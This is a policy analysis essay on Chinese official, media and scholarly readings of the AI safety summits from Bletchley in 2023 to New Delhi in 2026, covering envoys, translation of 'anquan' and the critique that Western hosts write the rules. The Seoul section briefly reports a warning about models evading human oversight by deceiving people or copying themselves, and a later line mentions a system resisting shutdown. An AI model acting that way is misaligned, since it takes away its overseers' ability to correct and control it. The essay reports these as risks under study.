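# How Chinese officials, state media and scholars have read the AI safety summits, 2023 to 2026

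## The four summits and who speaks in China about them

The AI safety summits are international meetings where governments, companies and researchers discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. The first was held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and the next three were in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Only the first had "Safety" in its title, but the name is still used for the whole series. China took part in all four and endorsed the closing document at three. Chinese officials, journalists and scholars have commented on the meetings from the start, and they disagree about what the meetings are for.

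### The four summits

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In the closing text, the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 attending countries, including China, and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models, whether through deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control. Britain kept part of the second day for a smaller group. The chair's statement from that session, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries and the EU as participants, but not China.

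South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024 and widened the theme to safety, innovation and inclusivity. Leaders met online on the first day and issued the Seoul Declaration. Ministers met in person on the second day and issued a separate statement. The hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by the Washington think tank CSIS. China attended but was not among the 27 countries that, with the EU, adopted the ministers' statement, according to *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

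France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. The closing statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), is mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy and the gap between rich and poor countries, with one short paragraph on "Trust and Safety". China signed it, along with 57 other states, the EU and the African Union Commission, but the United States and Britain did not.

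India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, under the motto "People, Planet and Progress". China and the United States both endorsed the nonbinding New Delhi Declaration, as Fortune reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The declaration had 88 endorsers at first, including international organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the number at 91. The text that the Embassy of India in Belgrade published as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) refers to "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" and does not contain the word "safety".

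China has therefore signed one document about catastrophic risk and two that are mainly about development. Chinese commentators can cite this record to support quite different views of the summits, so it matters who is speaking.

### Who speaks, and for whom

Alice Miller, a former China analyst at the CIA, ranked Chinese sources on the principle that a comment's weight depends on where the person or body issuing it stands in the institutional hierarchy. Michael Swaine of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, recorded her ranking in a footnote, and The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) turned it into a guide for journalists.

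Speeches by top leaders carry the most authority, and a few of them deal with AI. Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 with remarks on development, safety and international cooperation. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and follows Chinese policy closely, describes the speech in its *Special Edition* on the conference. Earlier that year, one of China's seven most senior officials warned at Davos against unrestrained competition in AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

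Two ministries matter here. The Ministry of Science and Technology sent its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, to lead the delegation at Bletchley. The Foreign Ministry handles at least part of the subject through its Department of Arms Control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* records that the department's director-general led the Chinese side in the first intergovernmental dialogue on AI with Britain in May 2025. The choice of department suggests the diplomats treat AI partly as a problem of international security, though it may just reflect which department had the staff.

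Xinhua, the state news agency, relays what leaders and ministries want the public to know. At sensitive moments, censors have reportedly told other outlets to run only Xinhua copy, for example on relations with the United States just before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. An editorial in People's Daily carries great weight because the paper belongs to the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party and an editorial represents the whole paper.

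The authority of People's Daily commentaries under the pen name "Zhong Sheng" is harder to judge. The name sounds like "voice of China" or "voice of the centre", and staff in the paper's international department seem to write them. The headline of the Lowy Institute's *Behind Zhong Sheng pseudonym* calls the column China's "official diplomatic voice". Swaine once ranked it as "quasi-authoritative" but in a later paper called it at best a prominent kind of non-authoritative source, which is the safer estimate to use.

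Global Times also belongs to People's Daily, but it is a commercial mass-market paper, and Miller held that nothing in it is authoritative in any meaningful sense. Foreign journalists quote it constantly because it is quick and quotable. 88 Bar's *Decoding the 'voice of China' through media reports* describes a trip Hillary Clinton made to Asia, when Global Times was caustic about her but a vice foreign minister, who was the better guide to what the leadership thought, was milder. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss still finds such papers useful as a sign of domestic pressure on the government and of how far public argument may go. China Daily, the English-language state newspaper, writes largely for foreigners. Here too, a column signed by an individual, such as a professor, carries less authority than a text that a committee wrote or approved.

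One news story can hold several of these layers. Huanqiu, the Global Times website, carried a report on Bletchley from the Shanghai outlet The Paper, *首个全球性AI声明* ("The first global AI statement"). The report includes Xinhua's account of Wu's speech, which gives the government's position, the British press's view that the summit was a rare show of global unity, and a summary of a dispute among Western scientists over whether fear of AI is overblown. Quoting the story only as "Chinese state media" leaves unclear whose view is being quoted.

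### What a scholar represents

Much of the Chinese commentary on the summits comes from academics. They often include members of two centres at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). CISS was founded in November 2018, offers policy suggestions to decision-makers, and has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution in Washington since 2019. Fudan University in Shanghai has several more centres, including one for American studies. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences is a large research body under the State Council, China's cabinet.

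A few individuals have more influence than their job titles suggest. In its work on CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) singled out three: Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council.

Grünberg and Stec (2024), in *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, sorted China's more than 1,900 think tanks by their distance from the state. They put the Academy and the university centres in a middle group they call "semi-official". Researchers there have more freedom than those inside ministries, but a parent institution supervises them and can veto what they do. They have less freedom when they address foreigners. Party leaders want scholars to help build China's "discourse power" (话语权), the ability to set the terms, agenda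 and rules of an international debate, and expect messages for audiences abroad to fit the official line, even in informal dialogues.

Some scholars depart from that line anyway. Grünberg and Stec cite Feng Yujun of Fudan, a consistent critic of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and offer three explanations for such cases: personal courage, dissent the authorities tolerate because it is useful, and dissent they have arranged. An outsider usually cannot tell which it is. The best available clue is the audience. A piece in English or in a foreign newspaper is more likely to be a curated message than one written in Chinese for Chinese readers, though the latter may not be candid either.

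There are also more ordinary reasons for caution. *What the 2025 U.S. National Security Strategy Reveals* (Li, 2026) describes how Chinese analysts published readings of the strategy within hours, competing for attention with bold analogies and sometimes letting a language model write the first draft. Their readings also reflected where they worked. Analysts near the trade and diplomatic bureaucracy looked for possible deals, while those in military institutions looked at alliances and technology controls. Li was not writing about AI summits, but the incentives in a summit week are unlikely to be very different.

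Mokry (2025) argues in *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?* that these experts do more than repeat the official line but are not independent, and that their influence on the government depends on how close they are to the party-state and how much the leadership signals that it wants advice. From 2015 the leadership asked more of think tanks; after 2016 it tightened control over universities and showed less interest in what their scholars thought. According to Chatham House, the academics and former officials who advise the leadership directly also tend to keep a low profile in the international media. The experts quoted in the press may well not be the ones whose advice reaches ministers.

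In October 2023, Yao and another Tsinghua scientist, Zhang Ya-Qin, joined Western colleagues in calling for an international regulator, compulsory registration of advanced AI systems, instant shutdown procedures, and a rule that developers spend 30% of their research budgets on safety. According to Huanqiu, the Financial Times took these proposals as an early sign of the position China might adopt. But the Chinese government had issued its own position five days earlier, and it contains no compulsory registration, shutdown procedure or spending rule. The two scientists' signatures did show that prominent people in China could say such things in public without evident trouble, but a scholar's statement can establish little more than that about the state.

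### The Global AI Governance Initiative

That official position is the Global AI Governance Initiative, a non-binding statement of principles about three pages long. China issued it on 20 October 2023, less than two weeks before Bletchley, and Wu promoted it at the summit. China was still promoting it two years later, as the first item in a set of documents it submitted to a United Nations commission. UNCTAD published the set in Chinese and English as *Contribution by China* (2025). Later Chinese speakers judge the summits against the Initiative, mainly against three of its clauses.

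Under the equal rights clause, all countries should have the same right to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". "Social system" covers the difference between a one-party state and a liberal democracy, so the clause rules out making access to AI depend on a country's form of government.

In the clause on exclusive groups, China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and opposes disrupting the global AI supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The text names no country, but the description fits American export controls on advanced chips, which were already in force. The Chinese original is a little sharper than the official English. It uses the adverb *maliciously* (恶意) for both obstructing other countries and cutting supply chains, and the translators dropped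 it both times. In looser political language, an exclusive group is called a "small circle" (小圈子), the stock Chinese phrase for a bloc of allies that shuts others out, usually one that the United States leads.

In the clause on the United Nations, China supports *discussions* within the UN framework on setting up an international institution to govern AI. It does not demand such a body or describe its powers, so the clause is weaker than people often make it sound. In the same paragraph, China also calls for developing countries to have more representation and voice, and for help in closing the gap between countries that have AI technology and skills and those that lack them, which the Chinese text calls the "intelligence divide" (智能鸿沟).

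The Initiative also includes safety language. In it, China calls for testing and assessment according to levels of risk and says that AI must always remain "under human control". That phrase is close to the concern about control in the Bletchley Declaration, and Chinese advocates of cooperation can cite it as an official statement.

### One word for safety and security

Translation complicates all of this because Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, as the Center for AI Policy noted in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), an article on Britain's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In English, safety means preventing accidents and general harm, while security usually implies an adversary. The renaming is nearly invisible in Chinese, and the title of the Bletchley meeting can also be read in Chinese as "AI Security Summit".

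Official translators choose between "safety" and "security" case by case. The Initiative calls for AI to have more *anquanxing* (安全性, the quality of being *anquan*), which the English version translates as "more secure". The Shanghai Declaration, which China issued at the World AI Conference in July 2024, uses the same noun in nearly the same list of qualities, but its English version has "safety". One sentence of the declaration uses *anquan* twice, and the English reads "AI safety, especially to data security". That sentence opens the chapter "Maintaining AI safety", which goes on to cover hacking, disinformation, terrorism and the theft of personal data. The chapter refers generally to human decision-making and supervision, but it does not otherwise address loss of control (失控), in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

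The word also has a political sense. In official usage, national *anquan* means first of all protecting the Communist Party's hold on power, as the dictionary Decoding China explains in its entry *Security*. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) goes further and argues, based on standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025, that key parts of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Two governments that sign the same sentence may therefore mean different things by it. Still, many Chinese speakers plainly do use the word to refer to accidents or loss of control, and the context usually makes clear which sense they mean.

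### Three readings

Chinese views of the summits fall into three main readings, each with some basis in the Initiative. On the rule-setting reading, Western governments use the summits to write rules that protect their lead in AI. On the club reading, the hosts have run the summits as a small circle that admits China and the developing countries only in part, or on others' terms. On the cooperation reading, the summits give rivals a chance to work together on dangers that no country can deal with alone, above all loss of control over AI.

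## What the ministries said about each summit

The ministries have judged the summits less often than these three readings might suggest. Their envoys used each meeting mainly to present the Global AI Governance Initiative, and much of what they said could have been said at any AI conference. No ministry seems to have published a full transcript of any envoy's speech. For Bletchley there are quotations from an official translation, and for Paris and New Delhi there are only summaries by ministries and state media.

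### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Wu Zhaohui told the opening plenary on 1 November that China was willing to "enhance our dialogue and communication in AI safety" with all sides, according to the translation that Coulter, Sandle and James quoted for Reuters. He said all countries have the right to develop and use AI "regardless of their size and scale", and should share knowledge and release the technology "on open source terms". The quoted translation does not include the Initiative's mention of "social system". Wu may have dropped it for a largely Western audience, or the interpreter may have shortened the sentence.

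Wu proposed that countries use AI to prevent risks, set up testing and assessment based on levels of risk, and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) from RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster. All three proposals come from the Initiative. In the quoted passages, Wu did not describe how people might lose control of AI or what would happen if they did. The Bletchley Declaration, which China endorsed at the same meeting, is much more explicit about catastrophic harm than Wu was.

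Wu also made "ensuring social security" a condition of developing AI. "Social security" here presumably translates *shehui anquan* (社会安全), the safety or security of society, and does not refer to pensions. The phrase is ambiguous because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security".

Wu's other main theme was developing countries. He told the plenary that the Global South should have more say in governing AI, according to *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway*, a China Daily report (Gale and Xing, 2023). He had planned to raise the theme. Before the meeting, China Daily relayed a state television report that he would promote the Initiative and reflect the Global South's concerns about AI.

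Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* gives a longer account of the delegation's position. The delegation called the meeting "an important platform for dialogue" and said it offered opportunities for exchange and cooperation on AI safety and governance. This is the most favourable comment on a summit that any Chinese delegation is on record as making. Diplomats say similar things about most meetings, so it is weak evidence of enthusiasm. But they can leave such remarks out, and the published accounts of the later speeches contain nothing equivalent.

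Most of the rest closely follows the opening of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Both texts describe AI governance as a task for all countries that bears on humanity's future, call for "sustainable security", and give development and security equal weight. The delegation to the British summit also called for more representation for developing countries and an international mechanism with universal participation, but did not name the United Nations. Besides mentioning the AI initiative, it offered to work with everyone on Xi Jinping's three broader foreign-policy programmes, the Global Development, Security and Civilization Initiatives.

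Wu called for a testing system that other parts of the government would have to build. *Central Financial Work Conference + US-China military communications + AI summit*, from the Berlin think tank MERICS, points out that his Ministry of Science and Technology does not deal with auditing algorithms or with testing and certifying models. It also describes Chinese agencies starting to compete for a role in AI diplomacy. The day after Wu's call, China stayed out of an agreement on testing models, and the ministry declined to explain why, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). Its lack of authority over testing could be part of the reason, but the ministry never said so.

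### An article and a briefing

The Times of London published an article by Zheng Zeguang, China's ambassador to Britain, on 11 November. The full text is in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article* (2023). Zheng opened with a few neutral sentences about the summit, saying that delegates had come to Bletchley to talk about the future and that leading players, including China, had set out their positions. He did not say whether the meeting had been useful. He then described China's AI industry, which he put at more than 4,300 companies worth over 500 billion yuan, and the Initiative, which he summarised as eleven proposals.

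Zheng's summary differs from Wu's speech in a few places. He called China "an advanced AI power", whereas ten days earlier the delegation had presented it "as a developing country", in the words of *Chinese vice science minister leads delegation to AI Summit in UK* (2023), a report by the state-run international channel CGTN. China uses the first description to claim a place among the countries that matter in AI and the second to speak for those that feel left out. Zheng was also more specific about dangers, mentioning terrorists, military uses, discrimination and threats to privacy. But when he paraphrased the Initiative's call for risk testing, he left out the line about human control, the most quotable part of Wu's speech.

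Zheng repeated China's support for discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI, and its opposition to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' progress. The remark about exclusive groups was probably not a complaint about Bletchley, even though Britain had just held a session for "like-minded" governments. Zheng was following a text that China had issued before the summit, and he ended by offering to work with Britain.

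Officials spoke more bluntly at a briefing in Beijing on 24 November, but not about the summit. The China Public Diplomacy Association, which is formally non-governmental but works under the Foreign Ministry's direction, hosted the briefing. Reporters from the United States, Russia, Britain, Japan and Singapore attended along with the Chinese press. The newsletter Geopolitechs, which covers Chinese technology policy, translated state television's report in *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its Global AI Governance Initiative*.

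Gao Lin, who headed the cybersecurity coordination bureau at the Cyberspace Administration, objected to the "malicious blockade" of the AI supply chain. He kept the word "malicious", which the Initiative's official English version leaves out. He then asked, "if we cannot develop together, how can we govern together?", an argument that does not appear in the quoted parts of Wu's speech. On this view, joint rules require access to the technology, and a country that withholds chips weakens its own claim to cooperation on safety. A critic could answer that countries have often agreed to limit shared dangers while refusing to trade in the relevant technology. Gao did not address this objection in the remarks that state television broadcast.

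Liu Bochao, a deputy director in the industry ministry's science and technology department, was more conciliatory. He welcomed Xi and President Biden's recent agreement to open a government dialogue on AI, and promised that his ministry would look for ways to cooperate with the American side. Neither man mentioned Bletchley in the quoted remarks, which came three weeks after the summit ended. Geopolitechs found it unusual for China to brief foreign reporters on AI governance in this way, and guessed that several agencies had been told to promote the national position. If so, that position was the Initiative, and the summit had been one place to promote it.

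### Seoul, May 2024

No Chinese ministry appears to have published a statement on the AI Seoul Summit, in Chinese or in English. A short notice may exist on a ministry website, but nothing comparable to Xinhua's account of Bletchley is easy to find. Even *Seoul session stresses AI safety in declaration* (Yang, 2024), a China Daily report, quotes the South Korean president and the British prime minister but no Chinese official.

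Information about China's part in the Seoul summit comes from the hosts. The participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes "China" among the governments, without naming its delegates, as well as the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI and the technology company Tencent. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says that China attended in person, joined the ministers' discussions on AI safety, and would be welcome in further work.

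China did not adopt the statement that came out of those discussions. In it, ministers recognised that models could pose severe risks if they helped people to make chemical or biological weapons, or if they evaded human oversight by deceiving people or copying and adapting themselves. No Chinese envoy is on record describing loss of control as fully at a summit. No ministry has said that China objected to the language, and other explanations are just as plausible. The hosts had invited China to only half the summit, and its delegation had little to announce because it had not signed anything.

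China's ministries said next to nothing about the second summit. General indifference to the summits is a less likely explanation, because Xi visited France that same month and the two countries issued a joint declaration on AI in which China said it was willing to take part in the third summit, in Paris.

### Paris, February 2025

On 7 February, the Foreign Ministry announced China's envoy to the Paris summit in a one-sentence notice, *President Xi Jinping's Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council* (2025). Zhang Guoqing, a vice premier and Politburo member, would attend at the host's invitation as Xi's special representative.

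A reporter from China Daily asked for more at that day's briefing, and since the paper is state-owned, the ministry had probably prepared its answer. Lin Jian, the spokesperson, gave two reasons for sending Zhang (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on February 7, 2025*, 2025). China wanted to carry out what Xi and President Macron had agreed in May 2024, and to show that it was responsible about "the development and security of AI", which Geopolitechs translated as "AI development and safety". Lin hoped the summit would build agreement on cooperation and help to implement the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members had adopted in September 2024. He also invited everyone to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He did not mention Bletchley or Seoul, or present Paris as the next step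 in a series about safety.

Zhang spoke on 10 February. Xinhua's summary on the government's website, *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), begins with his assurance that China was willing to work with other countries to "promote development, safeguard security" and share achievements in AI. He then described AI as a driving force of technological and industrial change, noted that Xi had introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, and called on other countries to develop AI for good, cooperate more on innovation, spread the benefits and improve global governance. The summary contains little else of substance, and its closest reference to danger is the word "security".

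Zhang also promoted events in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's summary, he invited developers to a conference there later that month, while CGTN's *China calls for common development, security in field of AI* (2025) reports that he invited all parties to the World AI Conference. He may well have done both. Each summary leaves out much of what he said, so he may also have raised subjects that neither outlet reported.

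The ministry gave its own verdict two days later, when another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered a question from state television (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025*, 2025). He said China had shown a "positive attitude toward promoting development and global governance of AI" by signing the closing statement. He was pleased that the statement referred to a General Assembly resolution on capacity-building for AI that China had sponsored, and that it listed the World AI Conference as a coming milestone. Both are Chinese projects, and the ministry seems to have valued the Paris statement partly because it gave them wider recognition.

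Agence France-Presse then asked about the United States' refusal to sign and about its vice president, JD Vance, who had told the summit that "authoritarian regimes" used AI to control their citizens. Guo mostly restated policy. He said that China took "the safety and security of AI" seriously, favoured open-source technology and helped developing countries, and that it opposed drawing ideological lines, stretching the idea of national security too far and politicising trade and technology. He did not name Vance or the United States and said nothing about the refusal to sign, passing up an easy chance to contrast China's behaviour with America's. State media and scholars said much more about Vance and the refusal.

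### New Delhi, February 2026

Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the plenary in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance published the fullest account of his remarks that is easy to find, in English, and credits it to the ministry (I-AIIG, 2026).

Chen presented the Initiative and described China's progress in AI. He called AI a "key driving force" of the current technological and industrial change, nearly the same phrase Zhang had used in Paris. He said AI also brought "risks and challenges" that countries had to face together, but the ministry's published account does not list any. He said China would work with all countries to carry out the UN resolution on capacity-building and would support AI development in the Global South. The account includes no opinion from him about the summit.

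The vice minister talked about development in the main hall at New Delhi, but some of the delegation's work was closer to the summits' original theme of safety. Wang Jingyu, an assistant researcher at the institute who travelled as an expert representative, took part in technical discussion of frontier risks at the "Frontier AI Safety Science Dialogue", an official side event run jointly by AI Safety Connect and the Brookings Institution. The institute's vice dean, Liang Zheng, had served as the Chinese expert in a working group on "Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency" and had made recommendations on the summit's final documents.

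### The three speeches side by side

In the published accounts, the envoys covered the same subjects very unevenly.

| | Wu Zhaohui, Bletchley, 2023 | Zhang Guoqing, Paris, 2025 | Chen Jiachang, New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Risk in general, with testing by level of risk | "Challenges" and security in general | "Risks and challenges" in general |
| Loss of control | Not described, but AI must stay under human control | Absent | Absent |
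| Developing countries | More say in governing AI, and help to close the intelligence divide | Not named; AI should benefit everyone | Support for their AI development |
| United Nations | Not named; an international mechanism open to all | Not named | Carry out the resolution on capacity-building |
| China's Initiative | Promoted | Promoted | Promoted |
| The summit itself | "An important platform for dialogue" (delegation) | No assessment | No assessment |

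None of the three is on record as naming a specific catastrophic danger, such as an AI-designed pathogen or a system that resists being shut down. Wu came closest with his sentence on human control, and the later accounts contain nothing similar.

China continued to call for human control of AI after 2023. In May 2025, three months after Paris, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said that the Initiative called for laws and technology to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Either the later summit envoys did not use the phrase, or the people who summarised their speeches left it out. Both possibilities suggest a change in what China wanted to emphasise at the summits rather than a change in policy. The hosts had also changed the theme, from safety at the meeting where Wu spoke to "People, Planet and Progress" at Chen's.

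The change in how the speeches treated developing countries was less obvious. Wu asked for developing countries, including China, to have a larger part in governing AI, while Chen offered them China's help in developing it. The two positions are compatible, and the delegation at Bletchley had already talked about closing gaps in technology, but Chen's offer implies that China has something to give. Between the two speeches, Chinese companies had released strong open models and China had led its resolution through the General Assembly.

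That resolution also explains part of the change on the United Nations. Wu could not have cited it, because it dates from July 2024. He could have repeated the Initiative's support for UN discussions of a new institution, as Zheng did in The Times, but the surviving accounts give no sign that he did. This may mean little, because ministry spokespeople linked Zhang's trip to the Global Digital Compact beforehand and to the capacity-building resolution afterwards, even though the summaries of his speech do not name the UN.

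### What the envoys' ranks suggest

China sent a vice minister to Bletchley, a vice premier to Paris and a vice minister to New Delhi. The public lists do not name its envoy to Seoul. If an envoy's rank reflects how much China valued a summit, China cared most about Paris, where safety had shrunk to a short paragraph, and less about New Delhi.

Sending Zhang to Paris raised the level of the delegation without making AI safety more prominent in it. Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) called the rank "significantly elevated" since Bletchley and noted that Wu, unlike Zhang, had not been Xi's special representative. It said Zhang oversees industry, information technology and work safety (preventing accidents in factories and mines), and approaches AI mainly as a way to modernise manufacturing. In 2024 he toured carmakers, robot plants and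 AI companies in several provinces and urged officials to bring AI into the main industrial supply chains.

The ministry's stated reason for sending Zhang had more to do with France than with AI, since Xi had made Macron a promise and kept it by sending a senior envoy. Xinhua reported that Macron thanked Xi for sending a special representative and reaffirmed France's "strategic autonomy", a phrase Chinese diplomats welcome because it implies some distance from Washington. France's place in Chinese foreign policy could explain why China sent Zhang even if it had no strong view of the summits.

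Bletchley is harder to interpret. Wu was junior to others at the second day's session, including the American vice president and the president of the European Commission, and Reuters mentioned protocol as one possible reason for his low profile there. But British officials were glad to have anyone from the Chinese government. NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023) quotes Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, calling China's attendance a "massive" gesture. Some British politicians had opposed inviting China, so its welcome was uncertain, and a vice minister was a cautious choice for a first meeting.

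In New Delhi the contrast with other delegations was plain. Heads of state and government attended, as India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) recorded, and Britain sent its deputy prime minister, according to the same ministry's notices (2026). Chen was well below them. Three facts count against calling this a snub:

- The summit fell during the Chinese New Year break. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2026* (2026), the spokesperson described a nine-day holiday that had only just ended.
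- China and India were repairing their relations, and the Indian news agency treated the expected visit of a vice minister as good news in IANS's *China likely to send delegation to India's AI Summit amid improving ties* (2026). A more senior Chinese diplomat, Ma Zhaoxu, had been in New Delhi for a strategic dialogue on 10 February, as recorded in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Executive Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu and Indian Foreign Secretary hold China-India* (2026).
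- Chen also spoke in May 2026 at a UN meeting on capacity-building that China itself co-chaired, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026). China is hardly likely to have been snubbing its own event.

China seems to usually send a vice minister of science to this kind of meeting, with Paris as the exception. There are only three cases, and China's relations with France offer a good explanation for the exception, so the delegates' ranks are weak evidence of whether China preferred a summit on development to one on safety.

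### Did China's leaders come to praise Bletchley?

Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, went further in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (2024), writing that China's leaders "now repeatedly praise Bletchley's positive role" in governing AI internationally. He quotes no leader to support this claim, which is part of his argument that Britain should use the goodwill from Bletchley to open talks with China on frontier risks. He published the piece on 18 October 2024, the day David Lammy, then Britain's foreign secretary, met his Chinese counterpart in Beijing.

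Official texts from the months after the summit contain little praise for it. The delegation's remark about an important platform was praise of a sort, but it came from a vice minister's team during the meeting. Zheng described Bletchley without assessing it, and the officials at the November briefing discussed other subjects. The Foreign Ministry's spokespeople did not mention the first summit before or after the Paris one, when a compliment would have been natural.

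The China-UK dialogue on AI, held in Beijing on 20 May 2025, is the fairest test since Singer wrote, because the officials were meeting specifically to discuss AI and Bletchley was Britain's best-known contribution to the subject. Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control director, brought colleagues from the planning commission, the science and industry ministries and the Cyberspace Administration. The Foreign Ministry's readout, *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reported agreement to keep talking about global governance, implement the Global Digital Compact and help developing countries build capacity. It did not mention Bletchley or any other summit.

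Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, brought up Bletchley in Paris in February 2025, when someone asked why China had no AI safety institute. According to *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025) ("Fu Ying discusses AI safety and governance during the Paris AI Action Summit"), from Tsinghua University's CISS, she answered that China had set up a network of institutions to do the same job. She cited China's attendance at Bletchley as a sign that it was engaged with the issue. She was defending China's record and did not praise the summit in that answer.

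None of this proves Singer wrong, because he was writing about what leaders had said by October 2024, and silence in 2025 does not show that they had said nothing earlier. By May 2025 Britain had also renamed its safety institute and declined to sign the Paris statement, so both sides may have had less reason to mention Bletchley. The most likely places to find the praise he had in mind are the joint declaration with France and the readouts of Chinese leaders' meetings with British ministers in 2024, when praising Bletchley would have been an easy way to please the guests.

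## The summits as a way for the West to write the rules

Chinese scholars and columnists began accusing summit hosts of writing rules for their own benefit before the first summit opened, though no Chinese envoy or spokesperson is on record as doing so. In 2023 they wrote mostly about British ambition. By 2024 they had moved to a more serious argument about technical standards and who gets to test AI models.

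### What Britain wanted from Bletchley

On the eve of the summit, Kankan News (2023), a Shanghai video news outlet, asked two scholars why Britain was holding it. Zhao Chen, who heads international relations research at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' Institute of European Studies, thought Britain wanted to become the leader in governing AI and to seize discourse power over the rules. He pointed to the government's AI white paper in March, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's meeting with the heads of DeepMind and OpenAI in May, and Sunak's agreement with President Biden in June to work together more closely on AI. But he also said that widespread fear of AI being misused or escaping control had made "guardrails" urgent.

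Shen Yi, who directs a research base on cyberspace governance at Fudan, was ruder. He said that Britain had lost standing since Brexit, and that Sunak wanted to get noticed, raise the country's status and distract people from his record at home. Shen expected him to fail. He argued that Britain had fallen far behind China and the United States in AI and lacked the strength and resources to keep such an effort going, and that getting the Americans and others to welcome British leadership would be even harder.

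Little of this was unique to China. O'Sullivan (2023) asked in *AI Safety Summit*, an article for Chatham House's magazine, whether Britain could "write the AI rulebook" and urged it to take a problem-solving role. CEPA, a Washington think tank, compared Sunak to an entrepreneur who finds a gap in the market, but left open whether Britain was the right country to fill it. Soliman (2023) called the summit a personal win for an "embattled" leader in *AI global governance regime gradually taking shape*. Sunak had said he wanted Britain to be the geographical home of AI regulation. So Zhao and Shen were probably right about the motives, but a host that wants prestige can still produce rules that are fair to everyone.

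### The argument in steps

Later that November, Liang Xiao (2023), a columnist for the state-run English-language weekly Beijing Review, wrote in *Rules or barriers?* that an AI rebellion against humanity still seemed like science fiction to most people. The column said it was more realistic to worry that the countries and companies ahead in AI would "try to maintain their advantages by setting the rules", which would deprive the Global South of a level playing field. It also saw a "strong possibility" that future Western rules would target China. However, it called both the Bletchley summit and its declaration landmarks, and its main claim was about what those ahead in AI might do.

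The idea predated the summits. Earlier in 2023, after a conference in the Netherlands, Zhu and Su (2023) wrote about military AI in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* ("Trends and new developments in the global security governance of AI"). They said that the United States and Europe saw building "soft rules", meaning norms without legal force, as a way to gain an advantage.

None of these writers sets out the whole argument, but their points fit together:

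1. The government that convenes first decides what the problem is.
2. If the problem is frontier risk, any solution depends on models, data and staff that only the leading companies have, so those companies and their governments get the most say.
3. Once tests and standards exist, governments and large companies can demand them of everyone, and late developers must pay to meet rules that they did not write.

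The argument does not depend on British officials having acted in bad faith. They may have sincerely feared advanced AI, and the rules could still have favoured the countries that were already ahead.

### Does the first host define the problem?

*Bletchley Park AI Summit* (2023), a commentary from the French think tank IRIS, noted that the organisers had chosen to focus on the most extreme risks of frontier models, although more general problems, such as unreliable models and manipulation, also needed attention. Its subtitle includes the phrase "smart lobbying".

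Gui Changni, an engineer at the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, argued in a 2024 article in the Journal of Strategy and Decision-Making that developing countries lack both expertise and discourse power, so international agendas mostly reflect developed countries' concerns and important documents rarely address development. Gui cited a count of AI ethics documents in which the United States had 21, the EU 19, Britain 13 and Japan 4, though the count does not show that anyone else has to follow them.

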